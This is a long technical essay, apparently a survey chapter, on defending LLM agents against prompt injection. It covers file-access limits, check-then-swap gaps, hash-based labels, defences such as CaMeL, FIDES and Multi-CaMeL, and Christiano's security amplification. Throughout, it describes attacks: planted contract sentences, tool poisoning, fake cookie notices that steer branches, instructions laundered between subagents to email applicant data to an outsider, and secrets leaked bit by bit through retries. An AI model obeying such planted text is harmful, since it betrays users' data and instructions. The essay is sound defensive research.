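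A server can also confuse its clients with one another. Some servers act as go-betweens and use a single identity at an outside service for all their clients. If the service remembers a user's approval of the go-between, a malicious client can use that approval without asking the user. *Security Best Practices* therefore requires go-betweens to get the user's consent for each client separately. It also forbids servers from accepting access tokens meant for another service.

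Developers have to set most of the limits on file access themselves. The protocol is phasing out Roots, which let a client specify the directories a server should use. Backslash Security reports that an agent in its own research opened 340 files across system and home directories.

### Content that changes after the check

An agent may check a file and then act on it after its contents have changed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in agents that handle banking, travel bookings, Slack messages and office work. They started with 97 simulated tasks and removed those about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls. In 56 of the remaining 66, a later step relied on something an earlier step had read, which could have changed in the meantime.

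They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. One rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans, but this only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Another checked for risky pairs of tool calls, and detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

The third defence merged each risky pair into a single tool, which removed the model's reasoning step between the check and the action. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why these shares are so much lower than 55 plans out of 66. They counted opportunities for an attack but staged no attacks, so the study doesn't measure how often one would succeed.

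*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only two papers on the problem. One is *Mind the Gap*. The other showed that ten open-source browser agents have the same gap, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

Shortening the gap between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 makes a randomly timed change about 24 times less likely to fall inside it. This doesn't help against somebody who controls the source, such as a website owner who shows one page to the checking program and another to the agent. References can also make the gap much longer. If a subagent checks a contract in March and the parent opens it by its path in June, anybody with write access has three months to replace it.

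### Labels computed from the content

Immutable entries, which Christiano and Ought chose for another reason, also close the gap between check and use, because the parent opens exactly the text that somebody checked. A hash lets the parent confirm this without trusting whoever runs the store. The label is computed from the content:

label = H(content)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, usually written as 64 characters. When an agent opens the label, the scaffold hashes what the store returned and compares the result with the label. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find another text with the same hash.

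An entry can contain the hashes of the entries it refers to, so one hash can protect a whole structure. For example, Ought would arrange the thousand-page book as a tree with ten references in each node. A reader who has the hash of the top node can verify any page by checking the three nodes that lead to it and the page itself, without opening the other 999 pages. The long tape in the strong HCH proof could be protected in the same way if each cell held the hash of the next.

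This has several costs:

- Editing one page of the book changes its hash and those of the three nodes above it, so everyone who uses the book needs a new top label.
- Agents often want the latest version, so the store also needs a name that can move from one hash to the next. Whoever controls that name can still swap the content.
- Old versions take up space, and deleting one breaks every reference to it.
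- A hash can reveal a short secret. Somebody who knows that an entry contains only a price can compute the hash of every likely price until one matches. Adding random text to the entry prevents this.
- A model may miscopy 64 characters. The scaffold can avoid this by showing the model #85 and keeping the hash in its table.

A hash also can't show who wrote the content. Anyone who can replace both the file and its hash can make them match, so the parent has to get the hash from a source it trusts.

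A digital signature can help because it ties content to the holder of a secret key. In the Agent2Agent protocol, every agent publishes a card listing its address, login requirements and capabilities. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that someone who swaps the card can send a client's requests to a different machine or remove a login requirement. Servers can sign their cards and clients can check the signatures, but both steps are optional in AG2's software. The client also has to know whose key to trust.

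The Model Context Protocol's rules on resources let a client subscribe to a document and receive a notice from the server when it changes. This keeps the client up to date if the server is honest, but a dishonest server can change the document without sending a notice.

### Instructions inside the label

A label is also text, and the parent reads it without opening anything. A parent that opens only a few of the 300 contracts will probably never see the planted sentence. But if the supplier puts the sentence in the file name, or in the opening lines shown as a preview, the parent reads it every time.

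Attackers already use tool descriptions in this way. In "tool poisoning", they hide instructions in the description that a model reads before deciding whether to use a tool. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source Model Context Protocol servers. A tool's description, like a label, helps the model choose.

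Other short texts from the server can also reach the model. Chang and McCaffrey's job handles can come with a status message written by the server, which the client may show to the model. Any questions the server sends during the job also pass through the client, and Chang and McCaffrey require clients to trust them no more than questions sent outside a job. When a reference fails to open, the error can contain text too. Alexander advises servers to explain that a basket has expired so the model can create a new one, but a malicious server could write something else in the error.

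Names can mislead even when they contain no instructions. In the Model Context Protocol, the sender of a message chooses the name that appears with it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises developers not to rely on these names for security decisions, because the protocol doesn't verify them.

The scaffold can avoid all this by writing the labels itself. It might show the parent "contract 212, 20,000 tokens, from an outside supplier", taking the number and the source from its own records. It can also choose error messages from a fixed list. The supplier still controls the contract's length, which could make it look worth opening, but can't put its own text in the label.

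The drawback is that a bare number gives the parent less information for choosing what to open. Agents in the chemistry experiment often skipped a report even when they had its table of contents, which is more informative than a number. A subagent could add a short description, but it has read the supplier's text and may repeat it in the description.

### When opening a reference has side effects

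Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* notes that Agent2Agent results can include web addresses. Opening a file on the company's own disk usually affects nobody else, but opening a web address sends a request to another computer. The site's owner learns when somebody opened the address and from which network. If an agent follows a planted instruction to add a customer's details to the address, the owner receives those too, even if the agent never uses the page that comes back.

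The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* limits such requests in two places. A tool's description of its inputs can refer to definitions stored at a web address, but software must not open those addresses automatically. Developers can offer a setting that opens them, but it must be off by default. Servers can also supply icons. Software should fetch these without sending login details, and only from the server's own site, to reduce the risk of leaking data to third parties.

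A malicious server can also return an address that leads to a machine inside the client's network that the server can't reach directly. The client makes the request and may reveal the answer in an error message. The client is again a confused deputy, because it uses its network access on behalf of whoever supplied the address. Forkast reports a scan by BlueRock Security in which 36.7% of more than 7,000 Model Context Protocol servers were potentially vulnerable to this kind of forged request.

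*Security Best Practices* recommends blocking private network addresses, checking every redirect and sending requests through a program that enforces these limits. Here too, the target can change after the check, because a domain name that led to a harmless machine can lead to an internal one moments later. The guidance therefore suggests keeping the address found during the check and using it for the request.

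Repeating a request can also cause trouble. In an earlier draft of Chang and McCaffrey's extension, the command for reading a job's status could also submit answers to the server's questions, so a client that retried a read might have submitted the same answers twice. They split the command into one for reading and one for submitting. According to National Security Agency guidance from May 2026, quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, the protocol still doesn't guarantee in general that repeating a request is harmless.

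Fetching each outside page only once reduces most of these risks. An ordinary program without login details opens the address, saves the page in the store and gives the agents a hash-based label for the copy. Twenty subagents can then read the same text without sending 20 requests. However, the copy can become outdated. The first request can also still leak data if a model wrote the address, so the program should accept only addresses that the user supplied or that lead to approved sites.

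### Faults and repairs

| Fault | Property violated | Repair | What the repair doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent opens something that the subagent couldn't | A reference gives no more access than its sender had | Capabilities that the scaffold keeps in a table for each agent | An agent that misuses a reference it rightly holds |
| An outsider guesses or finds a label | Only the intended holders can use a reference | Random labels, with an identity check on every use | Other agents that work for the same user |
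| Somebody swaps the content after a check | A label always leads to the same content | Immutable entries and hash-based labels | Content that was harmful or wrong from the start, and a label swapped along with it |
| An outsider writes the name, preview or description | Holding a reference exposes the parent to no outside text | Labels that the scaffold writes from its own records | Poor choices about what to open, and anything the parent reads after opening |
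| Opening an address leaks data or triggers an action | Opening a reference only reads | One fetch without login details from an approved address, then a stored copy | Whatever the first request reveals, and hostile text in the copy |

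## References that the planning model cannot open

The scaffold's tables limit which references an agent can use, but an agent with permission to open contract 212 will still read the planted sentence. In a stricter design, the model with tools receives untrusted text only as opaque references. It can pass the contract's label to another call or use the label in an action, but only a model without tools reads the contract itself.

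### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It uses two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model, which later papers often call the planner, takes the user's requests and has access to the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, so an injection that takes it over can do little by itself. The program, called the controller, runs the tools, stores results and controls which text each model sees.

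If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
3. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The planner tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

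The planner receives only two names. The controller hides both the email and the summary, because the quarantined model may repeat an injection from the email in its summary. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can show the planner the answer after checking that it is on the list.

In the same post, Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets outside text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also reads the summary, so an attacker could still use an email to trick the user into pasting private data into a website, for example.

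### CaMeL writes the plan first

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) found another flaw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the planner, which never reads the notes, will send the document there.

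DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a way to track where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before anything has opened a document.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
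3. When the program needs a fact from a text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the format of the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value that the program computes from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

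CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe a piece of data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which give their holder access to something. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs at each tool call.

The design also solves the problem of instructions inside labels, because the planner chooses the variable names before any model has read the data. It can also keep the user's documents hidden from the company that hosts the planner. Finding a price in a contract is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own machine may be enough to process the documents.

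### The contracts under CaMeL

Suppose a user asks for a table of prices and end dates from the 300 contracts, to go by email to Dana in purchasing. The planner might write this program:

```
rows = []
for name in list_contracts():
    text = read_contract(name)
    row = ask_quarantined("Find the price and end date", text)
    rows.append(row)
send_email(recipient="dana@example.com", body=rows)
```

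When the loop reaches contract 212, the interpreter labels the contract's text as coming from the supplier and readable by purchasing staff. The contract's row gets the same labels. The company's email policy might require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient have permission to read everything in the message. Dana's address comes from the user's request and Dana works in purchasing, so the email goes out.

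What the supplier can achieve depends on what the planted sentence asks for.

| The planted sentence asks the model to | Result |
|---|---|
| Email the payroll file to the supplier | Nothing happens, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no such step |
| Send the table to a different address | Nothing happens, because the address is already in the program |
| Report a lower price | Dana may receive the false price |
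| Recommend renewal | If the program asks for recommendations, Dana may receive the false one |

The last row is the attack from the original example, and CaMeL doesn't prevent it. The supplier only wanted to influence the content of the recommendation.

If the user had asked the system to email the contact person in each contract, the address would come from the supplier's text. The policy would then block the email or ask the user to approve it. CaMeL catches the false address for Bob in the same way.

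### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that all of an agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information, such as the user's request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the two-model design formally and concludes that an injection cannot add any calls.

Outside text can still affect which parts of the plan run. If the planner has written "if the answer is yes, send the renewal letter", an attacker can get the letter sent by planting a sentence that changes the answer from no to yes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The agents' plans often included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice in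 an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and landed on a site the attacker had chosen.

They then added two checks, one that compared the screenshot with the page's code and one that used a second model to confirm the first one's observations. Some versions of the attack still got through. Policies helped little because a click on a point of the screen can trigger any action, unlike "send email", which always does the same thing.

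The guarantee also assumes that the user's request, the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover requests planted through "Summarize with AI" buttons.

### FIDES lets the planner open some references

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Information-flow control means labelling data, working out the label of everything derived from it, and using the labels to restrict where the data can go.

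A FIDES label has two parts. Integrity is either T, for trusted, or U, for untrusted. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. If z comes from x and y, its label is the combination of theirs:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means taking the stricter of the two in each part. A combination of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. For example, if purchasing and legal staff may read contract 212, and purchasing and finance staff may read the company's budget, then only purchasing staff may read a comparison of the two.

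The planner's context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. Every action the planner chooses inherits that label. FIDES applies two basic policies to these actions. An action with consequences, such as a payment, is allowed only if it is trusted. An action that sends data out is allowed only if all the recipients may read the data. Developers can relax the trust requirement for particular inputs, for example by letting a message contain untrusted text if the recipient is trusted.

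When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides only those parts that would make the context's label stricter. The planner might see an email's date, but only a variable name for its body. It can then do three things with the variable:

- pass it to a tool without reading it
- have a quarantined model answer a question about it, which puts the answer in another variable
- open it, which makes the planner's context untrusted from then on

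A planner that opens contract 212 can therefore keep working, but the policy stops it from sending renewal letters. This restriction enforces David C's rule about a model's privileges.

FIDES also lets the planner open answers that are too short to contain an instruction. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The planner calls the quarantined model to check for a request, restricts its output to yes or no, and opens the result. If the result is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, which it passes to the calendar without opening. A policy can permit this because the emails have influenced the planner by only one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

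*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) bases its defence on limiting the types of data that a quarantined model can send to the planner. The quarantined model may send whole numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but never free text.

### How many bits an answer carries

A call that returns one of k options gives an attacker at most log₂ k bits of influence. If the planner makes n such calls, there are kⁿ possible sequences of answers, so the total is at most n log₂ k bits.

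| The quarantined model returns | Bits per call, at most | Bits over 20 calls, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 20 |
| One of four recommendations | 2 | 40 |
| One letter of the alphabet | 4.7 | 94 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 19.9 | 399 |
| A 200-word summary | about 4,400 | about 89,000 |

The last row assumes 267 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. These figures are upper limits because the quarantined model may ignore the attacker, and an honest answer is sometimes the one the attacker wants.

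If the planner asks one yes-or-no question about each of the 300 contracts, it receives 300 bits, and supplier 212 controls only one of them. If the planner instead asks whether each pair of contracts conflicts, contract 212 appears in 299 of the questions, so its supplier can influence 299 bits. Asking 20 questions about contract 212 alone, each with four possible answers, lets the supplier control 40 bits, enough to choose among about 1.1 trillion sequences of answers.

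Enough short answers can also add up to free text. Christiano's program for converting a message into a usable form deliberately combined answers in this way. A planner that asked for a supplier's message one letter at a time would end up with the whole message in its context, including any instruction in it. A policy based only on the type of each answer would not prevent this, so the scaffold would also need to keep a running total of how much the planner has received from each source.

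The number of bits in a false answer also doesn't measure the harm it can do. A single false "yes" can lead someone to renew a contract worth millions, while a false 200-word summary may do no harm if nobody acts on it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues used it to compare three planners running on GPT-4o. The basic planner reads everything. The variable-passing planner receives tool results only as references, which it can't open or ask about, while FIDES can do both. The completion rates were measured without attacks and are simple averages over the four environments. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

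| Planner | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 0 |
| Variable-passing | Off | 46.5% | 0 |
| Variable-passing | On | 45.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 0 |

Opaque references stopped every attack even without a policy, but the planner completed 38 percentage points fewer tasks. Letting the planner open variables recovered some of that loss but also let through 21 attacks, which the policy checks then stopped. With variable opening and policy checks together, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies, but 34 points fewer than a basic planner with no protection.

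Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic planner under the same policies grew to 16 points.

Results for CaMeL vary widely with the version and the policies. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran an adapted copy of CaMeL's published code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

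### When the next step depends on the text

CaMeL's planner has to write the program before the agent reads the documents. If a bill is in a foreign currency, for example, an ordinary agent can look up the exchange rate, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already covers that case. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. An ordinary agent can get this from the output itself, but developers who use CaMeL have to describe it in the documentation.

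Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo hides this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. (Under Costa and colleagues' broader definition, about 20 tasks depend on the data.) All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require replanning and contain helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of them. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because CaMeL completed no tasks. DRIFT, a defence that also starts with a plan but can revise it, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let through fewer than 1% of attacks.

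Foerster and colleagues respond that many tasks depend on the data less than they seem to, because a good planner can foresee most situations. They had their planner write programs that repeatedly observe the screen, check a guess about it and only then act. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches in CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of each plan was fallback steps that didn't run.

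They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the defended system completed 57% of the 109 tasks that Claude could do undefended, if a task counted as done when any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt per task, it completed 28%.

In the same experiments, CaMeL, which plans in advance, used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many because its planner rereads the whole history before every action.

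### Passing opaque references to subagents

A parent and its subagents can each run CaMeL and still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed this with three agents that used GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The text moved through the system like this:

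1. A database agent returned the records to the parent as a variable, and neither agent's planner saw them.
2. The parent's program had a quarantined model summarize the records.
3. The program pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent's planner read the whole request as its user's instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

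The planted text lost its untrusted status when it crossed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text will mix that text into an agent's instructions for at least one request.

Multi-CaMeL splits the parent's request into a message and a set of named variables. The message is text for the subagent's planner, and the interpreter rejects it if any part of it came from a tool. Everything else goes into the variables. The planner receives the variables' names and can write a program that uses the variables, but only the running program can read their contents. The values keep their labels, so the subagent can apply the same policies as the parent.

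The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among subagents and ran 949 attacks on each combination of model and defence. Neither version of CaMeL had any policies. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
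| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used the gap between agents. No attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5, but that doesn't mean the model is immune. These are standard attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

Completion rates fell less for newer models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

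Some tasks failed because they needed an unplanned step, and others because the parent couldn't read what it received. When a subagent found no data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for other dates, and the parent's program used it anyway.

Multi-CaMeL covers only trees of agents, in which every message passes between a parent and its subagent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and messages between peer agents to future work, so the guarantee doesn't extend to most of the shared stores that agent teams use.

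### Gaps in the labels

A policy can fail if the labels it checks are wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when a program uses that secret to decide whether to change a variable. Suppose a variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program changes it to false if a customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if this change runs, so when the balance is high, the variable keeps its original public label. The program can then email somebody if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

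A second leak comes from the ordinary code around the interpreter, which retries failed runs. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one bit. One bit would be tolerable, but retries let an attacker collect the whole secret a bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by not retrying failed runs, but it still has the first one.

FIDES doesn't track what an outsider could infer from the order in which an agent calls its tools, because Costa and colleagues judged that preventing this would block too many useful actions. Garby and colleagues object to FIDES's exception for short answers, because nobody looking at a particular run can tell whether a yes or no that the policy allowed was harmless or a leak.

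Their alternative is a small programming language in which every operation updates the labels, with computer-checked proofs that the labels can't miss a flow of this kind. An agent written in it stopped the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise recommends replacing CaMeL's Python with a simpler language made for security, because features such as Python's error handling make information flow hard to analyse.

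### Who writes the policies and who approves the exceptions

Somebody has to write the policies, deciding which actions have consequences, which sources to trust and who may read what. The CaMeL paper lists writing and maintaining them as a burden on users, and says that prompt injection is not yet solved. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on *AgentDyn* because each set of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that needs ordinary users to think about policies, and hopes for good default settings. FIDES goes some way towards this with a few general policies that apply to many tools.

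When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user for approval, but users who see many such requests tend to approve them all without reading. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unfair to hold this against the defences, because many ordinary agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, while an agent with labels has to ask only when the labels don't show that the action is safe.

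With o3-mini, a basic agent that asked about every action with consequences needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8 for those it completed. The basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without asking for approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

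Prudentia also lets the user approve a text instead of an action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, and the planner can then read it and do all ten without further approval. This saves nine approvals but makes a mistake more serious, because a planted sentence that the user overlooks gets the same authority as the user's own instructions. The researchers assumed that people would approve the right things, and they counted the approval requests without testing how carefully anyone read them.

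*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Microsoft had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described how to use information-flow control with the Model Context Protocol and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. In one scenario, a stranger uses an issue in a public code repository to tell the assistant to copy information from a private repository into a public comment. With the right labels, the policy on readers would block the comment even if the assistant had followed the instruction, because the public isn't allowed to read the private code.

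## Showing each model only a small piece of untrusted text

CaMeL and FIDES limit what a fooled model can do, but a quarantined model still reads all of contract 212, so the planted sentence can still change its recommendation. In October 2016, Christiano proposed a more radical design in which every document sits behind references and each worker opens only a few words. Perhaps no worker would then read enough of an attack for it to work.

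### Why more copies don't help

Christiano was thinking about people and about models trained to imitate them. He assumed that a careful person almost always cooperates, which means being honest, following instructions and helping the group notice its mistakes. Such a person might still go wrong by chance, say on one day in a million, but a large group can outvote the odd member. Christiano called an input an attack if it makes the person go wrong every time, as a clever argument for sabotage might. Voting doesn't help against an attack, because every copy of the person who sees it goes wrong.

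Security amplification is his name for combining many workers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, and he wanted each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty. After each round, a new model would learn to imitate the group, and copies of that model would form the next group. If each round made attacks 1,000 times harder to find, three rounds would make them a billion times harder. Amplification would remove only the weaknesses the models had inherited from people, and flaws from the training itself would need a separate remedy.

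### The phrase that nobody reads

Christiano's proposed method was meta-execution, whose basic operations he designed for factored cognition. Every decision becomes a question such as "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The worker who gets the question sees two labels in place of the state and the input, and decides how to break the input down. What later workers see depends partly on the input, which an attacker may control, and partly on how other workers chose to present it, so an attacker has to overcome those choices too.

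Christiano imagined a worker who fails on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire" and doesn't know about this weakness. To make the problem harder, he supposed that even thinking of the phrase is enough. A worker who saw "not playing so" might guess the ending and fail. A group could process a sentence containing the phrase like this:

1. The sentence arrives as "the string with list of characters [x]". Workers who each look at a few letters find where the words begin and end.
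2. The string becomes "the sentence with list of words [x]". A separate copy of the worker reads each word and stays available for questions. Colleagues can ask that copy whether its word is a verb, or whether it negates something, without seeing the word.
3. Other workers use the answers to build a description of the sentence's meaning, with each part behind its own reference.

| Reference | What a worker sees on opening it |
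|---|---|
| The whole sentence | The assertion that [x] satisfies property [y] |
| [y] | Does not satisfy the property [z] |
| [z] | Is currently performing action [w] |

A worker that only needs to know what kind of statement this is can stop at the first row. The scheme depends on workers returning answers by reference. If they returned text, the answers would be combined as they were passed back up, and the top worker would read a paraphrase that might contain the phrase.

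An attacker could still try to steer the workers into writing the phrase themselves. Christiano answered that workers can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard to force any particular unusual phrase. He didn't try to protect against common phrases, because a worker that fails on seeing "one more" is too weak a starting point to repair. A rare phrase will also turn up by chance in a long enough computation, but voting can handle these occasional failures.

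The first round of amplification might divide a thousand-word message into sentences, and a later round might divide the sentences into words, so nobody would have to read every message letter by letter from the start.

In contract 212, a worker near the top might see only that clause 31 is a request to [x] to do [y]. Contracts don't normally contain requests to whoever processes them, so the worker could report the clause as suspicious without reading the request. But the attack can also succeed through the request's meaning, even when its wording fools no one. This happens if one worker asks what to do about [y] and another replies that the document calls for a renewal and the group should recommend one.

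### When a sub-question is simpler

Christiano also sketched a mathematical argument. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and k₀ the complexity of the questions that are too simple to divide. If k₀ is less than k_A, the group can keep dividing any complicated question until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one worker.

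To define complexity, Christiano imagined that somebody asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, or ask about something that happened to him. Half the time, he would pick a random question, imagine how a group would answer it, and choose one of the sub-questions that came up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, then the complexity of Q is

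k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. A question with a complexity of 20 bits would come up about once in a million draws.

Now suppose that a sub-question Q′ can arise from several questions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and that each of them has N sub-questions. Half of all draws start with a random question and choose one of its N sub-questions, so

µ(Q′) ≥ ½ × Σ µ(Qᵢ) × 1/N = Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

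Q′ is simpler than the question Q that it actually came from if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when

µ(Q) / Σ µ(Qᵢ) < 1 / 2N

The left side is the probability that someone who sees only Q′ would guess Q correctly. With N = 16, this probability must be below 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each sub-question must discard about 5 bits of information about the question it came from. If a parent asks 300 sub-questions, one for each contract, each must discard about 9.2 bits.

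For example, "When did [a] happen?" can come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If 1,024 equally likely questions lead to it and N is 16, this question is at least 5 bits simpler than any of them. If only one question leads to it, the inequality allows it to be up to 5 bits more complex than that question. References help because the visible text is the same whatever [a] stands for, which means many more questions lead to it.

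An attacker can try to write the dangerous text as one long invented word. Dividing the sentence into words leaves that word intact, so the worker that opens it reads the whole attack. The group would have to divide the word as well.

Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one. The sketch also doesn't prove its main assumptions, including that the group can always find simpler pieces and that the simplest pieces are safe.

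### How many questions people could test

People could check the last assumption. Christiano estimated that a person who makes up a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that deliberately searching for weak spots would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as asking random questions. If the true figure is 50, ten people would find as many attacks in a year as 100 million random questions would.

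He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. In his measure of complexity, they correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. A test of 10⁸ random questions can also miss an attack that exists. If the attack has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the test would miss it about 37% of the time.

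A worker limited to 10⁸ possible inputs can be shown very little text. Two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10⁸ combinations, and seven make 10²⁸. Ordinary English is more predictable, so by one estimate the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ covers passages of roughly 10 to 38 words. With only 10⁸ possible inputs, a table of answers could replace the worker. One person filling in 200,000 entries a year would finish it in 500 years. Anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could do a job should also doubt that copies of the restricted worker could.

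Language models are a worse starting point than careful people. Telling a model to recommend renewal takes only about ten ordinary words, which is at the bottom of that range, and some models still follow such instructions. Christiano thought security amplification would probably fail if random inputs often caused trouble, just as voting fails when most voters are wrong.

### An argument that convinces at every level

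Somebody eventually has to judge whether an argument is sound, so hiding its words doesn't protect anyone from a bad one. Christiano's solution was to have workers judge the argument's structure. A worker might see only "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and pass the parts to others. If a single step is persuasive for bad reasons, another round of amplification can divide it further.

But an attacker might find an argument that still convinces the workers when they look at a summary of how they evaluated it, then at a summary of that evaluation, and so on. More rounds wouldn't stop this argument, so they could never make an attack harder to find than the argument itself.

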